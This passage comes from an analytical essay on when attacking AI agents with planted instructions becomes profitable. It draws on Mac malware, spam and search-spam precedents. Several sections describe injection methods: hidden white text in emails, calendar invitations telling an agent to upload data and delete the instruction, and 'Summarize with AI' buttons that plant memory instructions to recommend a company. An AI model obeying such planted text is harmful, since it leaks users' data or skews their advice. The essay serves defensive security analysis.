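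Cheap automation lowers C and can raise s, as it did when Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its texts. In a personal blog post, *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda argues that when the cost of an attack falls a thousandfold, the attacker's problem changes from choosing targets to making enough attempts. This is plausible if the attempts differ from one another, but a model that ignores the first of a million identical sentences will probably ignore the rest.

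### O'Donnell's tipping point

The second condition, the comparison with people, resembles an older puzzle about why Macs had so little malware. In "When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)", O'Donnell (2008) used a simple game-theory model to estimate when criminals would find Macs worth attacking.

The model assumes that every computer is worth the same amount, v, to an attacker. All non-Mac computers run antivirus software that stops a fraction d of attacks, while no Macs run any. Let f be the Mac's share of all computers. An attack on Macs then earns in proportion to f × v, and an attack on everything else earns in proportion to (1 − f) × (1 − d) × v. Switching to Macs pays when:

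f > (1 − f)(1 − d)

Collecting the terms in f gives f(2 − d) > 1 − d, so the tipping point is:

**f > (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)**

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks, which gives a Mac share of 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. A 2012 article carried by MacSurfer prints the original equation with f as the non-Mac share. Solving it gives f = 5/6, which leaves the same one-sixth for Macs.

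The result is very sensitive to d:

| Attacks stopped on the majority platform | Minority share at which switching pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Better defenses for the majority lower the threshold, because they make the undefended minority more attractive by comparison. (Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* attributes to O'Donnell a threshold of about 6% at 90% detection, but the equation gives 9.1%.)

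People had been predicting a wave of Mac malware for years by then. In *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains* (January 2008), Naraine wrote that a fake security program confirmed fears that the Mac had reached its tipping point. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) describes a collection of similar predictions going back to 2004, but the widespread attacks they predicted had not happened. The same article cites an estimate that Macs made up 11.7% to 17.6% of computers visiting popular websites in the United States, Canada and several European countries, close to O'Donnell's threshold.

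Flashback arrived about a year later, when the Mac's share was about 11% by the figure in ;login:. The worldwide share was lower, at just over 5% in 2011 according to Securelist, run by the security company Kaspersky. By either figure, the outbreak came well before the Mac's share reached the predicted 17%.

O'Donnell's explanation in the MacSurfer article is that antivirus software had become better than the model assumed. A test in March 2012 found detection rates from 93.1% to 99.7%. The article's writer put 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years earlier according to the article's market-share figures. With that correction, the outbreak came later than the model predicted instead of earlier. The range of detection rates people cited gives thresholds from 17% down to 0.3%, so the model could not have predicted when the outbreak would happen.

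It explained the long quiet period better. Securelist notes that a 2007 project called the "Month of Apple Bugs" showed that the Mac's software was full of exploitable flaws, years before criminals took much interest. The quiet had more to do with what attackers could earn than with how well Apple had built the system.

### The same comparison for agents and people

For planted instructions, the "platforms" are the agents and the people who read the same kind of page or message. Let a be the agents' share of those readings. Let s and v be the success rate and gain as before, with subscripts for agents and people. If the two attacks cost the same, switching from people to agents pays when:

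**a > (s_people × v_people) ÷ (s_people × v_people + s_agents × v_agents)**

With equal gains and an undefended minority, this reduces to O'Donnell's formula. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 people who see a scam page loses $200 to it. Each human reading is then worth 20 cents to the attacker.

| Success rate on agents | Gain per success | Value of one agent reading | Agent share at which switching pays |
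|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $3 | 4.8 cents | 81% |
| 15% | $3 | 45 cents | 31% |
| 1.6% | $200 | $3.20 | 6% |
| 15% | $200 | $30 | 0.7% |

If agents can be tricked only out of small sums, attackers should keep targeting people until agents do most of the reading. Switching to agents becomes profitable while they are still a small minority of readers if each can be tricked out of as much money as a person. Growth in agents' authority to make payments could therefore matter more than growth in the number of users.

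Several of O'Donnell's assumptions do not hold for agents. One is that the targets are undefended, but developers train agents to resist planted instructions and add detectors. Another is that attackers gain equally from each target. When asked in the Computerwoche article whether the model would work for smartphones, O'Donnell said the different value of a phone would be a big factor. The difference in value is probably wider for agents, which range from tools that can only summarize to tools that can spend money.

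An average share can also hide places where agents are already the main readers. Coding agents might make most of the visits to installation notes for an obscure software library, even if people still do nearly all the reading on the web as a whole. Such pages can cross the threshold first, and Zscaler's fake documentation page was aimed at coding agents.

The assumption that fails most seriously is that the attacker has to choose. In 2008 a program written for Windows did not run on a Mac, so time spent on one was time taken from the other. A scam email can carry a lure for the person and hidden text for the person's agent. Barracuda has already found phishing emails built this way. The attacker then doesn't compare agents with people at all, and adding the hidden text pays when:

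**extra income from agents > cost of the text + income lost from people**

Hidden text aimed at agents reduces a scam's income from people if it makes spam filters more likely to catch the message. Suppose a mailing earns $10,000 from people and the hidden text gets 2% more of the messages blocked. The text then has to bring in a little over $200 from agents to be worth adding, however few agents there are. For scams that can target people and agents in the same message, agents don't have to reach a particular share of readers before hidden text pays. It could therefore spread as an addition to existing crime well before anyone specializes in attacking agents.

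Competition between attackers should also blur the threshold. The more people attack Windows users, the less each of them earns, so some should move to Macs before the tipping point. If each platform offered a fixed pool of money that attackers split evenly, then with a 5% Mac share and 80% detection, about 21% of attackers would end up on Macs. No such shift had happened by 2011. A likely reason is that switching takes effort, since attackers have to spend time learning a new system. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model leaves this out.

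### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

Macs are one case of a general pattern. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) observed that most internet users ignore most security advice yet come to no harm in a given year. In a survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%.

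Their explanation is that mass attackers bear the cost of failed attacks as well as successful ones. Someone with a weak password may seem like a profitable target, but the attacker doesn't know who that is and has to try everyone, so the attack has to be profitable on average over the whole population.

The paper gives the example of a bank account holding $100, with a dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of people choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If the attack is that simple, others will try it too. With 100 attackers breaking into the same accounts, each can expect a hundredth of the money, or an average of one ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

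Theft through an agent depends on a similar chain of conditions. Suppose that 10% of the people who get a certain email have an agent that reads their mail, 20% of those agents can send files out without asking, 2% of those follow the planted instructions, and 1% of those can reach something the attacker can sell. The attack then works on 4 recipients in a million. If each successful attack earns $50, a million emails bring in $200.

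This is a good reason to expect a slow start, but a poor reason to expect slow growth afterward. As people adopt agents and give them more powers, several of these percentages rise together. If the first, second and fourth all double, the attack works on 32 people in a million and income rises eightfold.

Florêncio and Herley also point out that a profitable attack may not happen if another one is better. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN. But European shops also accepted American cards, which had no such protection, so thieves had little reason to use the method. Attacks on AI agents may be held back today for the same reason. Proofpoint speculates that criminals haven't changed their methods on a large scale because targeting people is still highly effective.

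Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this reluctance into a theory of timing. An exploit is a piece of code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. Developing a new one has a large upfront cost, while keeping an old one going costs very little. Their attacker therefore keeps using the old exploit until its income has fallen far enough, as users install patches, to justify paying for another. In the model, the attacker waits as long as:

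**C ÷ r ≥ 1 + M × δ ÷ (λ + δ)**

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, and M is the number of additional machines it would reach. λ is the rate at which users patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Suppose a new exploit would reach a million more machines worth 50 cents each, and λ is nine times δ, so that δ/(λ + δ) is 0.1. The attacker then waits if the exploit costs more than about $50,000, a tenth of the $500,000 those machines would bring in.

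To test the theory, the researchers used records of attacks that Symantec's products had detected on more than a million computers, collected in 2013 and covering up to three years. They paired successive attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than another attack on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

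The long delays fit the theory, but Allodi and colleagues note that a shortage of skilled exploit writers or difficulty finding suppliers could produce a similar pattern. Their data also cover mass attacks on ordinary software over a decade ago, so we can't assume the 800-day delay applies to agents. It does show that a known weakness can go largely unused for years.

### What would end the delay

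In an apparent exception from the same data, attackers used two exploits for the same version of Internet Explorer, although the theory predicts that they should need only one. When the researchers looked at the code, they found that the second exploit was essentially the first with parts rearranged and variables renamed. It took almost no work to make, so the attackers had no reason to wait. The theory treats the attacker who exploits every weakness as a special case, in which a new exploit costs almost nothing compared with the revenue per machine.

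Planted instructions are much closer to that special case than traditional exploits are, because they are ordinary sentences and a language model can produce a thousand variations in an afternoon. The expensive parts are finding out which texts work, getting agents to read them, and making money from the attack. A tool that bundles some of these steps spreads the cost over all its customers. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a security specialist who thought attacks on Macs were few because there was no market for Mac malware tools, so attackers had to build their own.

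The delay could also end because the old attacks stop making money. Better protection for people could cause this, just as better antivirus software for Windows lowered the threshold at which Macs became worth attacking. Agents that read mail and compare products for their users could also cause it, since a scam email can't fool a person who never reads it. Attackers would then have to target agents, even if agents were harder to trick than people.

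For attacks to pay, one text must also work on many agents. Florêncio and Herley conclude that diverse passwords protect a population better than strong ones do. Attackers often fail to exploit bad passwords because people choose different bad ones, and no single guess opens enough accounts to pay for itself. Agents are less diverse, since millions of users may share a few underlying models. An attacker who finds a text that works on a popular agent could use it on all of that agent's users.

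Shared models also make defense faster. Patches for ordinary software can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines, according to a study that Allodi and colleagues cite, but the developer of an online agent can update every copy at once. In the example above, patching ten times faster would lower the highest price worth paying for a new exploit from about $50,000 to about $5,500. This suggests that attacks using planted instructions would be profitable in short bursts between fixes. Those bursts may be enough for attackers who can replace a text for a few dollars.

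### Tools on sale

On criminal forums, Proofpoint's researchers found four kinds of tools, which generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. The email tool hides the instruction in white text on a white background below an ordinary phishing message. The calendar tool disguises it as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, so an agent summarizing the day's meetings would read it. The text told the agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction. Criminals were also planning to put instructions in online ads.

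Some of these products may not work. In one PDF, the command was in a part of the file that an agent might never process, and Proofpoint says it is debatable whether the trick would work. One ad hid its instruction in an image's alternative text, which the text-extraction software in Saxton's test left out. Customers of a new criminal service have little way of knowing whether it works before they pay.

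The advertisements show that some sellers expect demand, but not how many subscriptions they have sold. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had found no evidence of specific attacks using the tools, and described the activity as exploring and testing. This is consistent with the second condition not yet holding for most criminals.

Other forum evidence also suggests interest without mass adoption. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers criminals' own use of AI rather than attacks on AI agents, found a good deal of skepticism, but also more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with people who can put AI to work, including advertisements for prompt engineers. The same skills would be useful for writing planted instructions.

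On the Mac, a tool for making malware appeared before a large outbreak. In May 2011 a kit called Weyland-Yutani Bot went on sale, which let buyers create malware for Macs. Computerwoche quoted a security specialist who called it the first of its kind, and O'Donnell said that people were "testing the waters". The Flashback outbreak came 11 months later. This is only one case, and there is no evidence that the kit led to Flashback, so the interval can't be used as a forecast for agents.

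### Why marketers may move first

Ordinary businesses started sooner. In February 2026, Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* described companies that hid instructions behind summary buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations and stores the instruction, the instruction can affect answers weeks later. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

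Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind (the post's summary says "over 50"). They came from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to website plugins and free tools, including CiteMET, a package that supplies ready-made code for the buttons.

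These prompts resemble planted instructions, but they arrive when a user clicks a link, and they enter as the user's own request. A crawl for hidden text on web pages would miss most of them. Microsoft's numbers can't be used to calculate a prevalence or a growth rate, because they come from one 60-day period and the post doesn't give the total number of links reviewed.

They do show that the attacker's calculation is different for a marketer. The cost C is close to zero, because the company already has a website and visitors and only has to install a free plugin. It also gives up nothing, since the same page still sells to people. The company therefore meets the second condition, which most criminals still don't meet.

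The company can also collect its money easily, because when a user buys the product an assistant recommended, the payment is an ordinary sale that no bank will reverse. A marketer needs only an assistant that gives advice, which far more people have than the kind a thief needs, an agent that can pay or send out files. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues is consistent with this, since it found far more promotional texts than texts meant to steal data.

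The businesses' names are in the prompts, so an AI company could identify and penalize them, and customers might object. But a marketing department that sees the button as search-engine optimization may not think it is doing anything wrong. CiteMET's promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

It is unclear how well the prompts work. Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. A criminal has a reason to cancel a $150 subscription that earns nothing, but a company with a free button on its website has little reason to check whether the button works, or to remove it if it doesn't. Promotional instructions could therefore keep accumulating even if assistants learned to ignore nearly all of them.

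## Email spam: rapid growth, a plateau and a partial fall

Ordinary businesses also sent the first spam (unwanted bulk messages). In 1978 a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation invited about 400 users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to product demonstrations. In 1994 two American immigration lawyers posted advertisements for their help with the green card lottery to thousands of Usenet discussion groups.

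By 2001 spam was a regular nuisance but still a small part of email. Brightmail, which sold anti-spam software, classed 8% of the messages it processed that year as spam, according to ClickZ's *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release*. The share then rose to nearly 90% in 2010 and has since fallen by about half.

### The growth curve

The long records come from companies that sell spam filters, and the table combines several of these records. The security company Symantec later bought both Brightmail and MessageLabs. The last column converts each share into the number of spam messages per 100 legitimate ones.

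| Period | Company | Spam share of email | Spam per 100 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Brightmail | 8% | 9 |
| 2002 (expected late that year) | Brightmail | 40% | 67 |
| February 2003 | Brightmail | 42% | 72 |
| December 2003 | Brightmail | 58% | 138 |
| March 2004 | Brightmail | 63% | 170 |
| 2004 | MessageLabs | 73% | 270 |
| 2008 | MessageLabs | 81.2% | 432 |
| 2009 | MessageLabs | 87.7% | 713 |
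| 2010 | MessageLabs | 89.1% | 817 |
| January 2011 | Symantec | 78.6% | 367 |
| 2012 | Symantec and Kaspersky | about 70% | about 230 |
| 2016 | Kaspersky | about 58% | 138 |
| 2017 | Kaspersky | 56% | 127 |
| 2024 | Kaspersky | 47.3% | 90 |
| 2025 | Kaspersky | 45.0% | 82 |

Spam's share of email made its biggest jump in 2002, rising about fivefold. InternetNews' *Spam Under the Tree* gives Brightmail's estimate for that year, and InternetNews' monthly column *The Deadly Duo* (2004) gives its later figures. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* reports that MessageLabs' average rose from 40% in 2003 to 73% in 2004. Growth then slowed. Campus Technology's *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage* (2009) gives the 2008 figure, and SANS Internet Storm Center gives the 2010 average and a peak of 92.2% that August.

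The decline has been slower than the rise and is continuing. Bisson (2018) reports Kaspersky's figure that spam made up 56% of email in 2017. The newest annual figure, from Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports*, is 44.99% for 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from the year before, but spam still made up more than half of email in November and December 2025.

### Share, volume and who was counting

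Spam's share of email depends on the volume of legitimate mail as well as spam, so it can be a poor measure of how much spam people send. Brightmail's network filtered 85 billion messages in January 2004, of which 51 billion were spam. In March, as InternetNews reported, it filtered 93 billion, of which 58.6 billion were spam. Spam's share rose only three percentage points, but its volume rose 15% in two months, while legitimate mail barely changed.

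The share becomes even less sensitive to growth in spam as it approaches 100%. Between 2009 and 2010 it rose by only 1.4 points, while the amount of spam per legitimate message rose by about 15%. That is close to the 14% growth reported in THE Journal's *Spam Dominates E-Mail, Grows 14 Percent in 2010* (2010), which draws on volume figures from another security company, M86. From 2008 to 2010, spam per legitimate message nearly doubled. Some of the plateau therefore arose because a share cannot exceed 100%, however fast the volume grows.

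Published figures for spam's volume and its share of email aren't always consistent. Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reports that spam volume in January 2011 was 65.9% lower than a year earlier, but that spam's share of email had fallen only from 83.9% to 78.6%. If the volume of legitimate mail had stayed the same, the share would have dropped to 64%. Either people were sending half as much legitimate mail, which is hard to believe, or Symantec measured volume and share differently.

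Companies that sell spam filters have an interest in reporting high levels of spam, because alarming figures attract customers. They also measure the mail of people who have bought a filter, who may get more spam than most. Silicon Republic's *Report claims global spam levels have stabilised* shows how widely estimates varied. MessageLabs put spam's share of email at 94% in July 2004 and about 74% in November, while an Irish company, IE Internet, found an average of 28.56% in Irish email that year.

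The overall trend is more trustworthy than any single level. Microsoft's *A visual history of spam (and virus) email* charts years of spam saved by one engineer. It shows spam growing in 2001 and rising sharply in 2002, which matches Brightmail's series. The later decline is credible because Kaspersky sells security software and gains nothing by reporting that spam is shrinking.

Mail providers have the opposite interest, because low numbers make their filters look good. VerKo (2026) reports in *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца* that the Russian provider Mail received 38 billion messages in the third quarter of 2026 and blocked about 5 billion as unwanted. If the total includes the blocked messages, the spam share is 13%. Kaspersky's figure for Russian email in 2025 was 43%. Much of the gap could come from differences in what is counted as email, because providers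 can refuse connections from known spammers before any message arrives.

### How one sale in 12 million messages can pay

Advertisers had long used the post for the same purpose, but at a much higher price. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of direct mail at $250 to $1,000 per thousand items, with an average response rate of 2.15%. Spam cost less than $80 per *million* messages, even for customers who paid someone else to send it. Because this is less than a three-thousandth of the price of the cheapest direct mail, a spammer can make money from a response rate at which a mail-order company would lose heavily.

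Two arrangements kept the price of spamming down. Spammers used botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, whose owners unknowingly supply the machines and bandwidth. Spammers also joined affiliate programs, so they didn't need their own goods to sell. A merchant ran the online shop and took the payments, and spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 40% to 50% for pharmacies.

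Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a working botnet called Storm to find out how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's master servers handed out message templates and address lists, and worker computers sent the messages. Other infected machines, called proxies, passed traffic between the two. The researchers ran eight proxies and, whenever instructions for a pharmacy campaign came through, changed the links to point to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website that they had built. The recipients would have got the spam anyway.

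Visitors could fill a shopping cart on the copy, but when they clicked "Checkout" they got an error page before they could enter any card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though they could not know whether the person would have completed the purchase. The campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
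| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. With only 28 events, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 19 to 40, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns. Rates differed widely even among Storm's own campaigns, because people were much more likely to accept a free download than to order $100 of pills. Storm's fake electronic postcards, which tricked people into installing its malware, succeeded about once in every 265,000 messages, and an April Fool's version succeeded once in every 178,000.

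The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign would have earned around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At $9,500 a day, a year of continuous sending would bring in about $3.5 million.

Sending 350 million messages at the retail price would have cost more than $25,000, while a 50% commission on the orders came to less than $1,400, so hired spammers would have lost money. Delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to be profitable. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, because the campaign used nearly the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread the botnet. Their profit may have been thin enough for new defenses to threaten it.

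Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised had gross worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year, and that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in. The true ratio was probably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue.

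The revenue figure of $200 million is rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, gives it as about $300 million. The lower figure is consistent with the Storm experiment, though. MessageLabs estimated that spammers sent 107 billion messages a day in 2009, or about 39 trillion a year. At that volume, $200 million is about $5 per million messages, while Storm's pharmacy campaign would have made about $8 per million.

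Spam thus made up most of the world's email, although the industry's total revenue was only that of a medium-sized company. A forecaster who correctly predicted this low revenue might still have greatly underestimated the volume of spam.

### Filters that raised the volume

Better filters did not reduce spam at first. If a filter improves from letting through one message in ten to one in a hundred, a spammer has to send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. Sending more is the obvious response when extra messages cost almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues describe spammers responding to blocklists of known senders by relaying their mail through botnets, and then to filters that examined the text by varying every message and sending more.

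The spam that people received followed a different trend. MessageLabs' average spam share rose by 33 points from 2003 to 2004, but Pew Research Center found in early 2005 that spam bothered people less than it had a year before. The proportion of email users who said it made being online unpleasant or annoying fell from 77% to 67%, and the proportion who used email less because of it fell from 29% to 22%. This may be partly because people had become used to spam, but better filtering very likely helped.

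By 2008 the large providers' filters were extremely good, at least against the Storm botnet. The researchers added their test accounts to the botnet's address lists and checked which pharmacy messages reached the inbox. About one in 15,000 got through at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on fairly lenient settings, let through one in 760. The three big providers accounted for about a sixth of the addresses Storm targeted. Many smaller domains appeared to have no effective protection, and together they made up a considerable audience.

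A company that handles mail for hundreds of millions of people can learn from all of it and update one filter for everyone. As more mail moved to such companies, spammers lost the poorly defended inboxes their sales depended on. This shift probably explains much of the long decline, though nobody has measured its effect separately.

### Botnets and banks

Attempts to shut down the senders had faster but less dependable results. On November 11, 2008, network providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Spam fell by more than half almost overnight. In March 2009, spam's share of email in MessageLabs' data was still only 75.7%. But the average for 2009 was 87.7%, higher than in 2008, so the rebound must have been strong. Campus Technology reports that botnet operators responded by improving their backup systems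 to try to recover from the next shutdown in hours instead of weeks or months.

The Rustock botnet, which McColo's disconnection had also disrupted, was sending about 44 billion messages a day in 2010. In March 2011 Microsoft took it down with a court order that let US marshals seize its control servers. This time spam did not return to its old level.

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, studied the whole chain behind a spam advertisement, from the link in the message to the bank that processed the sale. The researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A single bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of their purchases, according to the project's page at ICIR, the research center where some of them worked. Spammers can replace a blocked web address within minutes, but a merchant that loses its bank has to find another one willing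 to take the risk.

Brand owners and card networks then went after these accounts, using test purchases to identify the banks. This made it harder for sellers to take card payments. One person in the business complained that, for some programs and countries, a seller was lucky if half of the payments went through.

Neither the Rustock takedown nor the pressure on payments can have started the fall in spam. By January 2011, two months before the Rustock seizure and four months before *Click Trajectories* appeared, spam volume was already down by about two-thirds from a year earlier. SpamIt, a large affiliate program for online pharmacies, had closed in the autumn of 2010, and some botnets stopped sending over the Christmas holidays. The takedown and the pressure on payments may have helped to keep spam from recovering as it had after McColo.

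Less spam has also not meant less crime. Spam and phishing at the Russian provider Mail fell by a third in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The company credits new filters but says attackers are turning to more targeted messages. CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports the same shift at Yandex, another Russian provider. Kaspersky blocked about 145 million malicious attachments in 2025, about 15% more than the year before, even as spam's share of email fell.

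### What a forecaster would have said in 2001

In 2001, a forecast of spam's share for 2004 and 2012 based only on Brightmail's 8% would have depended almost entirely on the growth rule chosen. The straight line in the table starts from an assumed zero in 1994. The two exponential rules apply to the ratio of spam to legitimate messages, so that the share stays below 100%.

| Rule | Forecast for 2004 | Forecast for 2012 |
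|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 8% |
| Straight line | 11% | 21% |
| Doubles every year | 41% | 99.4% |
| Triples every year | 70% | 99.99% |
| **Reported** | **63% to 73%** | **about 70%** |

The first two rules give figures that are far too low for both years. Tripling is almost exactly right for 2004, but by 2012 it gives about 15,000 spam messages for each legitimate one, when the real number was a little over two. A forecaster who had used it in the first three years would have had good reason to trust it, but its accuracy over that period did not show where the growth would stop.

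Even the good forecast for 2004 would have required luck, because the 8% figure gave no reason to assume tripling rather than doubling. Another year of data would not have solved the problem. Spam per legitimate message rose nearly eightfold between 2001, when spam's share of email was 8%, and 2002, when Brightmail estimated it at 40%. Continuing at that pace gives a share of more than 97% in 2004.

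Forecasts that looked only a few months ahead and drew on a year of monthly data did better. In December 2003 Brightmail expected spam to make up at least 65% of email in 2004, according to Datamation's *The Deadly Duo*. A month later InternetNews extended a rise of two points a month and projected nearly 80% by the end of the year, somewhat above MessageLabs' figure for November.

Others expected spam to collapse. At the World Economic Forum in January 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. He suggested measures such as charging senders or making their computers solve a puzzle for each message, so that bulk mailing would no longer be almost free. An interviewee in iTnews' *Spam hits new heights in February* also thought the problem would be under control in a couple of years, because filters would force spammers to send more and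 more messages until spamming was no longer profitable.

Spam's share of email rose for another six years, so the pessimists were right about the mail that spammers sent. The interviewee was roughly right about the mechanism but badly wrong about the timing, because sending cost so little that spammers could keep up with the filters for years. Gates's idea of charging senders was never widely adopted. The optimists were closer to the truth about the mail that people saw, since filtering had mostly brought the problem under control for people with accounts at large providers well before 2010.

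### Where the resemblance to agents holds

Sending planted instructions by email costs the same as sending spam. The hypothetical email attack earned $200 per million messages, more than twice what sending them would have cost in 2008. Attackers can also respond to better filters by sending more messages, as spammers did, so the number of planted instructions in email could rise because defenses are working.

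A spammer decides how many inboxes to target, but someone who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for agents to visit, and adding copies to pages that no agent reads has no effect. The cycle of filtering and rising volume should therefore be weaker on the open web than in email, calendar invitations and other channels that let strangers send text to a chosen recipient.

The defenders are similarly concentrated, since the developer of a popular online agent can update every copy at once, much as Gmail could update its filter. Some agents, perhaps those running on small open models, will probably be poorly defended, like the small domains that Storm could reach.

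However, users helped email filters by reporting spam, which has to be visible to sell anything. Mail still tracks those complaints, which fell by 20% over the past year. A planted instruction works best when the user never sees it, so developers can't count on millions of users to report the ones their detectors miss. A mail filter can also discard an entire unwanted message, whereas an agent often has to read and use the page that contains the planted text.

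Spam also depended on a person deciding to buy. Only 28 of the 10,522 visits to the copied pharmacy led to the checkout, and each buyer would then have needed to pay by card, through a bank that investigators could find. An agent that can pay in cryptocurrency on its own removes both obstacles. The pressure on payments that hurt pharmacy spam would still work against a business that plants text to promote its products, because its customers pay in the ordinary way.

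## Search-engine spam: manipulation by ordinary businesses

Site owners wrote text for machines to read long before AI agents existed. Search-engine spam, also called web spam, consists of pages and links made to rank higher in search results than they deserve. It is a closer precedent than email for planted instructions on the open web, because both spammers and people who plant instructions publish text and wait for a machine to collect it. Much of this spam came from businesses selling legal goods, often with help from consultants in search-engine optimization (SEO), the trade of getting pages to rank well.

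### A signal worth faking

Online sales in the United States reached $69.2 billion in 2004, about 1.9% of all sales, a figure that *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) uses to explain why spam existed. The paper also cites a study in which about 80% of search users looked at no more than the first three pages of results. Most users therefore did not see a shop that ranked lower, and a shop that moved up gained customers without paying for advertisements.

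Search engines rank pages by measurable signals, such as the words on a page or the links to it. Faking a signal pays if it costs less than the extra customers are worth, so each signal that search engines relied on attracted its own kind of spam.

The first signal was the text itself. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), describe a standard measure of how well a page matches a search word:

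**score = (share of the page's words that are the search word) × (all pages ÷ pages containing the word)**

If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of 40 pages, the score is 6/30 × 40/4, or 2. Pasting in 30 more copies of the word raises its share to 36 out of 60 and triples the score. This "keyword stuffing" took only a little typing. Site owners hid the extra words so they wouldn't put off visitors, either by making them the same color as the background or by using cloaking to show them only to the search engine. Search engines responded by giving little or no weight to the keyword tags in a page's header and relying more on links from other sites, which a page's owner could not simply type in.

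PageRank, the link-based score behind Google's original ranking, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Spammers answered with link farms, large groups of pages that exist to link to a target page. In the best arrangement that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, every page in the farm links to the target and the target links back to all of them. Let *b* be the small score that a page gets with no incoming links, and suppose that pages pass on 85% of their score through their links, the usual setting. A farm of *n* pages then gives:

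**target's score = b × (1 + 0.85n) ÷ (1 − 0.85²)**

With 1,000 pages, the target's score is about 3,070 times *b*, and doubling the farm roughly doubles the score. The spammer had to pay to register and host the pages. According to the taxonomy, this had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but prices had since fallen so far that link farms were very common.

Researchers proposed scoring sites by starting from a hand-picked set of reputable ones and passing trust along their links, since reputable sites seldom link to spam. A refinement, *Topical TrustRank*, left up to 43.1% less spam among the top-ranked sites than the original method. The easy phase of link spam ended in 2012 with Penguin, a change to Google's ranking that demoted sites with manipulative links, so a link farm could now hurt the site that paid for it.

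A spammer can also exploit the reputation of an established site, either by buying an expired domain that still has old links pointing to it or by hacking a site. Hacking takes only the effort of finding sites with weak security. Google (2021) described intruders who posed as the owners of hacked sites and used Google's tools for site owners to request indexing of their spam pages. It called hacked spam "still rampant" in 2020. A year later, Google (2022) reported a 70% reduction, which it credited to SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detector.

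Content farms manipulated search results without breaking into other sites. They paid writers small fees to produce huge numbers of shallow articles, each matched to something people search for. The articles were readable and on topic, so tests for keyword stuffing did not catch them. Google's Panda update in 2011 made this tactic harder by assessing the quality of whole sites, so that many poor articles could lower the ranking of everything else on the site.

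Language models then removed most of the cost of hiring writers. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against three practices: "scaled content abuse" (mass-producing pages, by machine or by hand, mainly to manipulate rankings), the reuse of expired domains, and "site reputation abuse", in which a page ranks well only because a reputable site hosts it. Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update* reports that Google aimed to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%.

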